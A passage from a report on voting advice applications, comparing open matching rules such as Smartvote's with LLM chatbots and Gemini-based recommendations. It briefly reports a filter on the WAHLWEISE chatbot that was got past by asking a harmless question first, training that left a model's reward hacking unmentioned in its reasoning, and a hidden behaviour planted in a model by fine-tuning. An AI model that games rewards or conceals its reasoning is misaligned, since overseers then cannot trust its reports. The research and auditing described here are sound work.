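5. **Find the matches.** An ordinary distance formula compares the completed set of answers with those of the candidates. Bachmann and colleagues use the city-block distance and take the 36 nearest candidates in the canton of Zurich, which has 36 seats in the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament.

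As an invented example, suppose a = 0, b = 2 and c = 0.5 for a question about raising the retirement age. A voter at x = 1, y = 0 then has an 88% chance of answering "yes", and a voter at x = −1, y = 0 has a 12% chance.

Much of this method can still be inspected. Each question needs only three fitted numbers, so a 75-question survey needs 225. Each question also has a straight line on the map where "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Von Däniken's *A Faster Path to Tailor-Made Voting Advice* describes the line for a question about leaving the Schengen treaty, which abolished routine border checks between member countries. Most candidates on one side of the line belong to the Swiss People's Party or the Federal Democratic Union, and most candidates on the other side belong to the remaining parties. An auditor can check any prediction with the fitted numbers, but would also need a record of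 the random conversions in step 2 to repeat the fitting exactly.

Recommendations from the spatial model are harder to explain than those from a distance formula alone. In a distance formula, changing one answer changes only that question's contribution, whereas in the spatial model it moves the voter on the map and changes the predictions for every question the voter skipped. An explanation such as "Change your answer on housing and B leads" may still be true, but the reason may be that the model now predicts a different answer on defence spending, a question the voter skipped.

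The map also leaves out much of the variation in people's answers, especially voters'. Berdoz and colleagues found that the first three principal components captured more than half the variation in candidates' answers but only about 30% of the variation in voters' answers. Candidates tend to follow party platforms, while voters combine opinions more freely. A model that learns from candidates' answers may therefore predict that an unusual voter will answer like a conventional party supporter.

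Voters who stop early get better advice from an adaptive questionnaire. *Fast and Adaptive Questionnaires for Voting Advice Applications* (Bachmann, Sarasua and Bernstein, 2024) reports that recommendations from Smartvote's short questionnaire were less than 40% accurate. An adaptive version with a related spatial model reached 74% with the same number of questions.

Smartvote now uses a model of this family for its political map, but not for its recommendations. Smartvote's *Methodenbeschreibung* (2026) for the map, dated 1 September, explains that the software gives candidates provisional positions, fits a logistic regression for each question, moves the candidates to fit their answers better, and repeats the process until the positions settle. The previous version, documented in January (Smartvote, 2026), used a different statistical technique. Both versions are dated, so readers can tell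 which method was in force.

Smartvote acknowledges that it names the map's axes after fitting the map, that the names are subjective, and that an axis can change meaning between elections. It can also fit the map to the candidates who answer first, then place those who answer later without refitting the questions. This keeps the map stable but gives early respondents more influence over its shape. The recommendation doesn't use the map, so none of this affects which candidate ranks first.

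### Eleven weaknesses in an open rule

In 2019, Smartvote described its recommendation as a purely mathematical and politically completely neutral measure, but acknowledged in the same document that other formulas would produce different results. Berdoz and colleagues measured these differences, and their results are hard to reconcile with the claim of neutrality.

The data came from the 2019 and 2023 National Council elections. After the researchers removed duplicates, test runs and apparently random clicking, the 2023 data covered 485,838 voters and 4,983 candidates. Their basic method was to change one part of the system, recalculate the recommendations and compare each party's or candidate's visibility before and after. For each voter, they counted as many top matches as the canton has seats, the number Smartvote displays most prominently. The results for the two elections were similar,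 and the published figures are for 2023.

Berdoz and colleagues found 11 weaknesses and sorted them by who could exploit them. The gains below are the best case for whoever benefits most. A gain of 100% means that visibility doubled.

| Who could exploit it | Weakness | Largest estimated gain in visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates and parties | Optimising a candidate's answers by computer | 259% |
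| Candidates and parties | Giving moderate answers throughout | 248% |
| Candidates and parties | Fielding more candidates | 345% |
| Candidates and parties | Filling a list with candidates who answer alike | Not estimated |
| Operator | Changing the matching rule | 105% |
| Operator | Changing the order of the questions | 6% |
| Operator | Changing the numerical weights | About 15% |
| Operator | Changing how the site calculates the displayed percentage | Not estimated |
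| Operator | Choosing how to break ties | 210% |
| Question designers | Selecting favourable questions | 261% |
| Question designers | Adding questions that overlap with favourable ones | Not estimated |

These are simulations of what someone could do. Berdoz and colleagues don't report that any candidate, party or operator had manipulated Smartvote. The evidence for the figures also varies in strength. For instance, the evidence that parties benefit from fielding more candidates is a correlation in the canton of Zurich between a party's number of candidates relative to its votes and its share of recommendations.

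#### Moderate answers

Berdoz and colleagues think the most serious risk is a party moderating its answers, because this is easy to do and hard to detect. The party only has to change each "yes" to "rather yes" and each "no" to "rather no". It stays on the same side of every issue, so nobody can easily show that its answers are dishonest.

This works under the Euclidean rule because squaring gives large differences more weight. Suppose a voter is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no". A candidate who takes a firm position will differ from the voter by either 0 or 100, so the average squared difference is 5,000. A candidate who answers "rather yes" or "rather no" will differ by 25 or 75, which reduces the average to 3,125. Under the city-block rule, the average difference is 50 for both candidates. This rule reduces the moderate candidate's advantage but does not remove it, because some voters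 choose the "rather" options themselves, and a moderate candidate is closer to them on average under either rule.

The researchers also created an artificial candidate for each canton. A computer repeatedly changed the candidate's 75 answers, searching for the combination that would appear in the most voters' top matches. In Zurich, the artificial candidate appeared in 53% of voters' top matches, compared with 25% for the most visible real candidate. Only two of the artificial candidate's answers were at either end of the scale.

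#### The choice of questions

To test how much question designers can influence results, Berdoz and colleagues selected the existing questions that most favoured each party in the canton of St Gallen. With the 12 questions that favoured them most, the Greens would have been 120% more visible than with the full questionnaire. Another party's visibility could have risen by as much as 261%. These gains required no slanted wording and no change in voters' or candidates' answers.

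The result supports earlier work in Belgium. *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans, 2009) used the answers of a random sample of 1,000 Belgians to simulate 500,000 ways of choosing 36 statements from a list of 50. Different selections favoured different parties.

Overlapping questions make an issue count twice, as when a questionnaire asks whether the state should do something and later asks whether it should refrain from doing it. The overlap is usually less obvious than that, and arises because people's answers to one question tend to predict their answers to another. Berdoz and colleagues found clusters of Smartvote questions with correlations of about 0.8, where 1 would mean that one answer perfectly predicts the other. The published weights don't show this overlap, so an outsider needs the answers as well as the formula to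 find it.

#### The choice of rule

The most direct test of the matching rule used the same voters, candidates and answers with seven different distance functions. Besides the two already described, Berdoz and colleagues tried these:

- Agreement count, which counts identical answers and ignores how far apart the others are.
- Angular distance, which mainly compares which side of neutral two people are on across all the questions and pays less attention to how strongly they answer.
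- City-block with a bonus, which gives extra credit when the voter and candidate share a strong opinion.
- A hybrid, which averages the city-block distance with a measure of whether the two are on the same side.
- Mahalanobis distance, a version of the Euclidean distance that corrects for overlap between questions.

| Rule | Used by | Average shift in party visibility | Effect of moderating answers | Effect of hardening answers | Voters whose top list is from their preferred party |
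|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Smartvote until 2025 | 23.0% | +207% | −71% | 41.0% |
| City-block | Wahl-O-Mat, Smartvote now | 14.3% | +46% | −50% | 41.8% |
| Angular | None listed | 4.1% | −27% | −13% | 40.2% |
| Agreement count | StemWijzer | 3.6% | −36% | −4% | 35.7% |
| Mahalanobis | None listed | 29.2% | +305% | −69% | 29.0% |
| City-block with bonus | Smartvote until 2010 | 15.5% | −81% | +27% | 37.9% |
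| Hybrid | EUVox in 2014 | 5.3% | −55% | −12% | 40.2% |

The two "effect" columns show how a party's visibility would change, on average, if all its candidates moderated or hardened their answers while everyone else's stayed the same. Smartvote's old Euclidean rule heavily rewarded moderation, while the rule it had used until 2010 favoured candidates with strong answers. Neither tactic helps a party under angular distance, agreement count or the hybrid.

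The choice of matching rule could substantially change how often a party was recommended. The Centre party received 21.9% of the top recommendations under the Euclidean rule, 19.7% under city-block and 13.1% under city-block with a bonus. The right-wing Swiss People's Party rose from 6.4% to 7.3% and then to 9.0% under the same three rules. *The design effects of voting advice applications* (Louwerse and Rosema, 2014) found that most users of the Dutch StemWijzer would have received different advice under another spatial model.

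The average shift column shows how far each rule departs from the others, not how far it is from the truth. For each of the eight largest parties, Berdoz and colleagues compared visibility under one rule with the median under the other six, then averaged the differences. A rule that resembles most of the others will therefore score well even if they all share the same fault. Vote shares are not a neutral reference either, because Smartvote's users are not typical of the electorate. The formulas don't determine which standard would be fair to the parties.

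The last column has a similar limitation, since it assumes that voters already know which party suits them best, but it is still useful for comparison. The city-block rule does slightly better than the Euclidean one on this measure, so Smartvote could reduce the reward for moderation without losing accuracy.

Elections themselves pose the same difficulty. Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, describe an election with 11 voters and four candidates in which three established counting methods each produce a different winner from the same ballots. Stockinger, Maas and colleagues cite an argument that a VAA likewise can't reflect the election neutrally. An operator has to choose a rule and justify it on grounds other than its being mathematical.

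### How openness exposed the bias

An open matching rule can therefore be biased. Smartvote's formula was public, yet the bias remained in it for years, and researchers had to run the formula on the answers of hundreds of thousands of voters to measure how the bias affected the parties.

Because the rule was public, Berdoz and colleagues could replace one part at a time and attribute the resulting change to that part. They could identify the squared differences as one reason centrist candidates appeared unusually often, calculate what would happen without the squaring, and propose a replacement. Of the ten VAAs whose methods they compare, they list only one, iSideWith, as having undisclosed question weights. An outsider could test iSideWith's recommendations but would have to guess those weights to repeat the experiment exactly.

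Any voter can recompute their own result using the open formula, but measuring a party's visibility requires answers from a realistic population of voters. Politools supplied the study with these answers under terms that keep the dataset private. Findings like these therefore require both an open formula and some way for researchers to use sensitive data.

Smartvote has since made two changes that Berdoz and colleagues proposed. It adopted the city-block rule, which was one of the options Politools was reviewing when the study appeared. It also changed how it matches voters with party lists. It used to score every candidate on a list and then average the scores, which favoured lists whose candidates all answered alike. According to Smartvote, it now averages the candidates' answers first and compares the voter's answers with that average.

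Suppose a voter answers 50 on a budget question, and the two candidates on a list answer 0 and 100. Under the old method, both candidates are 50 away from the voter, while the new method averages their answers to 50, a perfect match. Averaging removes the penalty for diverse lists, but it can make a deeply divided list look moderate. Smartvote doesn't give a reason for either change, so the study's influence is plausible but unconfirmed.

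### Whether openness invites gaming

Candidates and parties can also read a published formula. They have an incentive to use it to become more visible, and some may do so. In *Read Between the Lines*, Dieing and Siefken (2025) studied 20 German municipal VAAs from 2024 for what they call hedging, where a party chooses the neutral answer but reveals a definite position in its written explanation. This makes the resulting advice misleading.

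Keeping the formula secret would do little to stop this. A party doesn't need the formula to suspect that a neutral answer will offend fewer people. It could also work out much of the rule from the site if the site shows candidates' answers and match scores. In the worked example, a campaign worker posing as the voter would see candidate B score either 62.5% or 81.25%, which would distinguish the Euclidean rule from the city-block one. The operator could prevent this only by hiding the scores or the candidates' answers, which voters come to the site to see.

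Secrecy is more useful for voter data than for matching rules. Optimising a candidate's answers by computer requires information about how voters answer, which privacy rules already protect. But this protection is limited. In Zurich, Berdoz and colleagues needed only 1% of the voters' data, which covered about 1,050 people, roughly the size of an ordinary opinion poll. The candidate they created from it appeared in 52% of top matches, almost as many as with the full dataset. In some smaller cantons, 1% was too little. In Neuchâtel, an artificial candidate based on 67 voters reached 33%, well below the 46% of the most visible real candidate.

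Temporary secrecy can also help, and it doesn't require keeping the matching rule secret permanently. Smartvote's candidates complete their answers before the questionnaire opens to voters and generally can't change them afterwards, which stops them from adjusting their positions in response to the results. Berdoz and colleagues published their paper after the 2023 election and well before the next one in 2027, so that Politools had time to fix the weaknesses.

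Keeping the matching rule permanently secret would most protect the people who run the system. The operator or the question designers can exploit seven of the 11 weaknesses, and they know the rule whether or not it is public. If an operator secretly changed the weights to help parties of the centre, outsiders might notice that those parties had become more visible, but they would have no published weights to compare with the results. Secrecy would therefore make some manipulation by candidates slightly harder, but it would make much of the manipulation by insiders easier to conceal.

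Changing the rule is a better defence against moderate answers. Smartvote's move to the city-block distance should reduce the average gain from 207% to 46%, judging by the 2023 data. Berdoz and colleagues also suggest limiting candidates to "yes" or "no" while voters keep all four options, or showing how far each candidate's answers are from the party average. The first would prevent candidates from expressing a qualified opinion, and the second might make an honest dissenter look like someone gaming the system. The researchers stress that nobody has tested their proposals extensively.

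Angular distance would remove the average gain from moderating or hardening answers, and would lower the share of voters matched with their preferred party by only 1.6 percentage points compared with city-block. But it would be harder to explain, because few voters could check the angle between two lists of 75 answers, while most can follow a sum of differences. Agreement count also removes both gains and is the easiest rule to understand, but it lowers the share of voters matched with their preferred party by about six percentage points compared with city-block.

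## What can no longer be checked when a language model replaces the matching rule

Researchers traced part of Smartvote's bias to the squared differences by changing one part of the system and leaving the rest alone. How far they could still do this with a language model depends on which part the model takes over. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and distinguishes between systems in which the LLM itself produces the recommendations and those in which it assists a conventional recommender, for example by describing items or cleaning up data. In a political recommender, an LLM could supply the parties' positions, score the match, label or filter items, or write the explanation.

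### Supplying the parties' positions

In the Wahl-O-Mat, a party's position is the answer the party sent in, so anyone can look it up. When an LLM supplies the position, an outsider can still compare it with the party's own answer, if the party has given one. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for two voter information chatbots, Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE, shortly before Germany's federal election of February 2025. Both chatbots search the parties' manifestos for relevant passages and have an LLM write an answer from them (retrieval-augmented generation). The researchers asked each chatbot where five parties stood on all 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements, using two wordings of the question.

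Wahl.Chat's answers differed from the parties' own in 25% of cases and were the exact opposite in 5.5%. WAHLWEISE's answers differed in 54%. Its refusals and "no clear position" replies were counted as neutral, so part of that figure reflects missing answers rather than false ones. But WAHLWEISE also made some glaring errors, such as reporting that the SPD, the chancellor's party, had no clear position on military aid to Ukraine, which the party's manifesto explicitly supported.

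Errors at this rate would matter if a matching rule used the affected positions. With 38 equally weighted statements and the Wahl-O-Mat's rule, reversing one position changes a party's score by up to 2.6 percentage points, and changing a "yes" to "neutral" changes it by up to half as much. At Wahl.Chat's error rates, a party would have about two reversed positions and seven smaller errors, which could change its score by about 14 percentage points if they all shifted it in the same direction. Many would cancel out in practice, but an outsider would have to check every position to find out.

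Wahl.Chat links to its sources, so readers can still check the passage behind an answer, but they cannot see how the LLM derived a party's position from it. For example, the liberal FDP had agreed with the Wahl-O-Mat statement that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels. Wahl.Chat's answer cited the party's support for climate-friendly technology and emissions trading, and concluded that the party might oppose the statement. Readers who disagree with this inference have no coding rule to correct.

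A chatbot that answers from training alone gives the reader no source passage to check. *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning* (Dickson, 2026) reports on an experiment by Google Research and the Technion in which frontier models had stored 95–98% of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. If models recall party positions as they do other facts, the same model could attribute different positions to the same party depending on how long it reasons.

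### Scoring the match

Atkinson and Saproza used an LLM for the entire matching step. They divided their German survey data into files of 20 respondents, uploaded them one by one to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and asked it to add a column naming the party each person should vote for.

The output was a party's name with no score. This is typical of generative recommendation, which *Large Language Models for Generative Recommendation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes as producing an item directly instead of calculating a ranking score for each candidate. An outsider therefore has no distance to recompute, and can't see how close the second-placed party came or which issue decided the result.

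It is also hard to tell which information the model used. Atkinson and Saproza say that Gemini received only policy preferences and priorities, but their description of the data lists the party each respondent had voted for among the columns they kept before making the files. They may have removed that column before uploading. If they didn't, Gemini could have used it, and readers couldn't tell from the recommendations alone. Smartvote's formula has no term for past votes. It also treats each voter separately, whereas Gemini received 20 people's answers together, so one person's advice might have depended on who else was in the file.

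A tester can still experiment by changing one answer, running the model many times and counting how often the recommended party changes. This measures the effect of that answer for one kind of voter and one version of the model, but it does not yield a rule that other voters could use to predict their own results.

### Labelling and filtering items

A recommender often has to determine whether an article is political, which party it concerns or whether a post is spam. If the operator uses a keyword list, an outsider who has the list can apply it and get the same labels. An LLM can recognise a political article that contains none of the keywords, but an outsider can then check only the labels. Operators are most likely to replace keyword lists with LLMs in feeds, and X already uses its Grok model in its feed.

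The LLM may also alter the data about the user. Wang and colleagues describe systems that use an LLM to find clicks that were probably accidental and give them less weight or delete them. One of these, LLM4DSR, replaces suspect items in a user's history with alternatives that the LLM suggests. In a news feed, such a system might treat a conservative reader's single click on a left-wing article as accidental and remove it. An auditor who recomputed the ranking from the cleaned data would get the published result and would not notice that the click was missing.

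This loss is easier to limit than the loss of the matching rule. If the operator keeps the original data with the LLM's labels, an auditor can inspect each label and recompute everything that follows from it. RuleAgent, another system in the survey, uses an LLM to discover rules for removing noise rather than to judge each click. If an operator published such rules, outsiders could apply them without the LLM.

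### Six causes of irreproducible answers

The most familiar cause of variation between runs is random sampling. Dormuth and colleagues asked ChatGPT for its own view of every Wahl-O-Mat statement, repeated this five times and scored the answers with the Wahl-O-Mat formula. ChatGPT's agreement with the SPD hardly varied, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.7 percentage points, but the figure was 10.2 points for the centre-right CDU and 11.8 for the Left Party. The researchers cleared ChatGPT's memory before each run, though they couldn't rule out small updates to the model between runs.

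Wording had a larger effect on WAHLWEISE. One version of the question offered three answers (the party agrees with the statement, rejects it or is neutral), while the other offered only two (the party agrees or does not). For 99 of the 190 pairs of party and statement, WAHLWEISE's answer was agreement or neutrality under the three-way question and disagreement under the two-way one. No pair moved in the opposite direction. Chance would have produced some movement both ways, so the wording must account for most of the shift. Voters who type their own questions choose a wording without knowing that it can affect the answer.

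The order of a conversation can also affect the answer. In one test, a user asked WAHLWEISE two versions of a misspelt question about which party was closest to the "Free National Socialists", a neo-Nazi group. The only differences were the capitalisation and the user's earlier questions. WAHLWEISE answered one version by saying that no party shared the group's values, and the other by naming the FDP.

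Operators can also change a model without notice. Wahl.Chat first answered that the Greens were probably against abolishing the EU's extra tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Asked the same question two days later, it answered that the party had no clear position. Dormuth and colleagues repeated some of their tests about a week after finishing the main ones and could not reproduce all the results, particularly for Wahl.Chat. They could not tell whether the cause was an update, chance or the chatbot's memory of earlier questions. With Smartvote, a reader could at least consult the dated method documents.

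Hidden instructions and filters are a fourth cause. Users of general chatbots normally don't see the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt). The closest measured example in voting advice is a filter in WAHLWEISE, which refused to give any party's position on the Wahl-O-Mat's abortion statement. Dormuth and colleagues tried 54 terms from the website of Germany's domestic intelligence agency. WAHLWEISE blocked 43, answered two and replied to the other nine that it lacked context. They got every blocked term past the filter by putting a harmless question about education first. Such tests show how the filter treats the terms tried, but they can't produce the complete list of blocked terms.

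Training can also give a model criteria that nobody specified. Gemini's advice differed from Atkinson and Saproza's distance formula for 32% of voters. They suggest that Gemini may have placed the parties differently from the experts whose ratings the formula used, or given the issues its own weights. It may also have followed a directional logic, which favours a party firmly on the voter's side of an issue over a more moderate party that is closer. Each of these would be a legitimate design choice in a VAA if the operator announced it. The researchers could only guess at the reason, and the developer might not know it either. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind were surprised to find that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour came from its initial training and from imitating example answers, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model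 for good results.

The last cause is the knowledge cut-off, the date at which a model's training text ends. Atkinson and Saproza note that an LLM is unlikely to include promises made during the campaign unless it searches the web, though they did not measure how many recommendations this affected. The problem is clearest for new parties such as the BSW, which was founded in January 2024. A model trained only on text up to 2023 could not contain its programme. A developer can easily publish the cut-off date, but a voter can't tell from it how accurately the model learned earlier positions.

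### Whether the model's own explanation can replace inspection

A chatbot can give reasons for its advice in plain language, which most matching rules don't do. But according to *On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models* (Said, 2024), LLM explanations tend to justify a recommendation by telling users why it might suit them, rather than analyse how the algorithm arrived at it. Said searched two years of computing literature and found 232 candidate papers, but only six used an LLM to explain recommendations.

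Users may well prefer the justification. In an experiment with 97 participants that Said reviews, people preferred LLM-written explanations to conventional ones because they were more detailed, creative and informative. In another experiment, 94 participants who received film recommendations from ChatGPT did not find explanations based on their own tastes significantly more effective or persuasive than generic ones, unless the films were a random selection. Persuasiveness also played a key part in how they judged an explanation's quality. Such ratings can't show whether an explanation is faithful, because participants see only the text, not what caused the recommendation. This matters more for parties than for films, because a persuasive but false reason for choosing a party would undermine the judgement that the explanation is supposed to support.

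One exchange in the German tests shows that a stated reason can have little to do with the answer. The CDU had told the Wahl-O-Mat that it was neutral on restricting the right to strike in critical infrastructure. WAHLWEISE replied to the three-way question that the CDU agreed, citing the party's plans to modernise labour law and working hours. When asked the two-way question, it replied that the CDU disagreed, again citing modern labour law and flexible hours. It gave the same reason for opposite answers, so that reason can't have decided between them. The wording of the question probably did, but WAHLWEISE didn't mention it in either explanation.

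Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but training can make that reasoning a less complete record of what caused the answer. Google's October 2026 safety report, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that put pressure on this reasoning. Wording about reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores an answer, fell by 61%, while the share of such hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Penalising a chatbot for mentioning party preferences in its reasoning might likewise remove the mentions without removing the preferences.

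Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps.

Another approach is to have a separate LLM explain the recommender. In *RecExplainer*, Lei, Lian and colleagues (2023) trained an LLM to imitate a black-box recommender's choices, and in some versions also gave it the recommender's internal numbers for each user and item. They then asked it whether a user would like an item and why. Since there were no correct explanations to compare the answers with, they rated each answer on a four-point scale. Answers with the wrong prediction got the lowest mark, and the others were rated on how relevant, informative and persuasive the explanation was. A high mark therefore means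 that the LLM and the recommender agreed on the result and the explanation read well. The two systems could still have reached the result in different ways, which is Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another.

The counterfactual test takes two calculations with an open formula, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot. If the chatbot replies that housing decided its recommendation, a tester can change the user's answer on housing and see whether the recommended party changes. But if the chatbot often names different parties for identical answers, a change after one edit is very weak evidence that housing affected the recommendation. The tester therefore needs many runs with and without the edit, and must repeat them when the model changes.

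### What fixed settings and open weights restore

Several of the six causes have technical remedies, and an operator could combine them:

| Measure | What outsiders can do again | What they still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, dated model version | Repeat a test on the same model after the election | Whether instructions or chance affected a particular answer |
| Zero temperature | Get the same answer to an identical prompt, if the hardware and software are also the same | Whether a reworded question would lead to the same party |
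| Published instructions and filters | Read what the operator told the model to do | How closely the model follows the instructions |
| Open weights | Run the model privately and calculate how probable each party's name was | Which of the voter's answers made that party more probable, except by repeated experiments |

Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each word. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable next word. Services that process many users' requests together can still give varying answers, because tiny rounding differences sometimes change which word is most probable. Even a perfect zero-temperature run would not have solved WAHLWEISE's problem with wording, because it would have consistently given one answer to the three-way question and a different one to the two-way question. A temperature of zero can also hide how close a result was. If the model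 gives one party a probability of 51% and another 49%, every voter with the same answers will see only the first party.

Open weights restore more of the ability to check the system than the other measures do. An auditor who has them can read the model's probabilities for each next word, use these to calculate the probability of each party's name, and rank the parties by it. Others can recompute this score, but unlike Smartvote's, it doesn't divide into one contribution per question.

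Outsiders can download the weights of Llama, the Meta model that WAHLWEISE runs on, but to reproduce WAHLWEISE's answers they would also need its filters, its instructions, its collection of manifesto passages and the program that selects passages from that collection. If an operator published all this and fixed the version, the system would be observable but still not explainable.

### Readable profiles of the user

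Another remedy is to have the LLM write something that people can check before the system ranks anything. *TEARS* (Penaloza, Wu and Gouvert, 2025) describes a film and book recommender in which an LLM turns a user's ratings into a profile of about 170 words. The user can read the profile, correct it and get new recommendations. A second model converts the profile into numbers, which the system mixes with the hidden numbers that a conventional recommender learns from the same ratings. A setting called α controls the mixture, from 0 (only the hidden numbers) to 1 (only the profile).

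Each recommender was scored on how many of the films that users went on to rate highly appeared in its top 20. On the MovieLens dataset, a conventional black-box recommender scored 0.30. A basic version that used only text profiles scored about 0.26, while the mixture scored between 0.31 and 0.32. GPT-4-turbo, recommending films by itself from a few examples, scored only 0.03. Making profiles readable therefore reduced accuracy when the recommender relied on text alone, and the mixture recovered the loss by bringing back numbers that users can't read.

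Penaloza and colleagues also tested whether editing the profile changed the recommendations. They had GPT replace one sentence with a description of a film that ranked between 100th and 500th, and the film typically rose by tens of places. In a political recommender, a profile might state that a voter wants higher pensions and opposes nuclear power, and the voter could correct any errors. This makes the system's picture of the user observable, but a neural network still turns the profile into a ranking. The LLM can also write two significantly different profiles from the same ratings, especially for users with long histories, so someone has to save the version that the system used.

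### Looking inside the model

None of these measures explains why a model preferred one party to another. That is a task for interpretability research, which studies a network's internal parts, and its prospects improved in 2026. A neuron is one of the small units of calculation in a network. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that many researchers had misread the evidence in believing that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts, which would make it useless as an explanation. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative signals separately and estimates that about 90% of these signals in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and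 warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

Research at Anthropic also supports this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) summarise an earlier finding that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. They also compared the neurons of open models before and after extra training that had planted a hidden behaviour, and the comparison helped an auditor discover that behaviour. This result is the most relevant to political recommenders, because a similar comparison might expose an operator who had secretly trained an open model to favour one party, provided that the auditor had the weights of both versions.

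Other researchers doubt that readable neurons make a whole model readable. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. The two estimates don't directly contradict each other, because someone can recognise what most of the parts respond to without knowing how they combine to produce an answer.

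The number of neurons involved supports the doubters. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer of one model raised its prediction error by just 2.9%. But when the same limit was applied to 23 open models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest for each fragment of text. A Smartvote match has at most 75 terms, one for each question. To account for a chatbot's recommendation in the same way, an auditor would have to follow hundreds of neurons in every layer, for every fragment of the voter's question and of the reply.

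## Controlled comparisons of language-model advice with matching rules

Researchers can compare a language model's advice with that of an open matching rule by giving both data on the same voters, even though they can't follow how the model reaches its advice. Atkinson and Saproza did this in November 2026 with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Their data came from the German Longitudinal Election Study, an academic survey of 7,337 people conducted after the 2025 federal election. They kept the 6,022 respondents who reported voting.

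### The congruence measure

The survey asked about three issues in the form the experiment needed: taxes versus social services, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 1 to 11 for each issue and rated its importance to them from 1 to 5. For the positions of seven parties, Atkinson and Saproza used the 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which specialists in each country's politics place its parties on similar scales. They then calculated how well each party suited each voter:

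congruenceⱼ = − Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is party j's position and wᵢ is the importance the voter gives the issue. The score is the city-block distance that Smartvote now uses, with a minus sign so that a higher number means a better match. Perfect agreement scores 0, and a two-point disagreement on an issue of importance 5 lowers the score by 10.

The distance rule recommends the party with the highest congruence. Two subtractions then compare this party, Gemini's choice and the party the person voted for:

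congruence gained = congruence of Gemini's party − congruence of the party voted for

congruence missed = highest available congruence − congruence of Gemini's party

Congruence missed can't be negative, because the same formula chooses the benchmark party and scores the advice. The distance rule gets the best possible score by definition, and Gemini can at best tie with it. The experiment could therefore show how far an LLM falls short of this rule, but it could not show that the LLM gives better advice.

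### Gains over the voters' own choices

Just over half of the voters would have chosen a more congruent party if they had followed Gemini's advice. Just over a third had already voted for the recommended party, and just over 12% would have got a worse match. The average gain in congruence was 7.84, equivalent to moving about 1.5 points closer to one's party on an issue of maximum importance.

These gains apply only to the three issues. Atkinson and Saproza point out that people have many other reasons for choosing a party, so a voter who cares most about pensions could gain congruence on this measure and still be worse off.

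Gemini chose the same party as the distance rule for just under 70% of voters. Disagreement with the rule doesn't prove that the advice is bad, since open rules also disagree with one another.

The gains were larger for voters who knew less about politics. Atkinson and Saproza's regression, which controlled for the party each person had supported, predicted gains 43% higher for people with the least political interest than for those with the most, and 32% higher for people with the least formal education than for those with the most. They describe this as a remedial effect of the LLM.

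The improvement a voter would have got by following the distance rule equals congruence gained plus congruence missed. Congruence missed hardly varied with education or political interest, so the rule would have given these voters about the same extra benefit as Gemini did. They gained more because their own votes were further from their best match. The argument for giving them a chatbot therefore depends on how many of them it would reach.

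### More recommendations for the AfD

Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters. The distance rule recommended it to 19% or 20% (the paper gives both figures), so Gemini recommended the party to roughly 600 more of the 6,022 voters. Gemini recommended Die Linke, the Left Party, to under 2% of voters, compared with 5% under the rule. It also seldom recommended the BSW.

Just under 15% of respondents said they had voted for the AfD, but this figure is a weaker comparison than the matching rule. Some AfD voters may have been reluctant to report their vote, and the three issues can't capture the stigma that keeps other people from voting for the party. Gemini and the rule used the same survey answers, so neither problem explains the gap between them.

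Gemini usually chose a different party from the rule, but one on the same side of politics. Most of the extra voters it matched with the AfD were voters the rule had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Most of the voters it moved away from Die Linke went to the centre-left SPD. The main exception was a sizeable group that it moved from the SPD to the CDU/CSU. Some of these movements cancelled out, so an auditor who looked only at the totals for the CDU/CSU, SPD and Greens would have seen little wrong.

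Atkinson and Saproza asked Gemini to advise all the voters again. It recommended the same party as before to 85% of them and agreed with the rule for 67% of all voters. The party totals were nearly identical in both runs, so chance can't explain the extra AfD recommendations.

### Why the cause remains unknown

As the previous section mentioned, the gap may exist because Gemini places the parties differently from the experts, weights the issues differently or follows a directional logic. Atkinson and Saproza also suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the training data than Die Linke and the BSW because it has attracted so much media and academic attention. They can't tell which explanation is right, because any of them could produce the same recommendations.

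An invented example shows how much easier this is with a formula. On all three scales, higher numbers are further to the right:

| | Taxes and services | Immigration | Climate and growth | Congruence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance to the voter | 3 | 5 | 2 | – |
| Voter's position | 7 | 9 | 7 | – |
| Party P | 8 | 8 | 8 | −10 |
| Party Q | 8 | 11 | 10 | −19 |

The distance rule recommends P. Suppose another system recommends Q, and a critic tries out the possible reasons one at a time:

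- Different placement: if P stood at 6 on immigration instead of 8, its congruence would fall to −20 and Q would lead.
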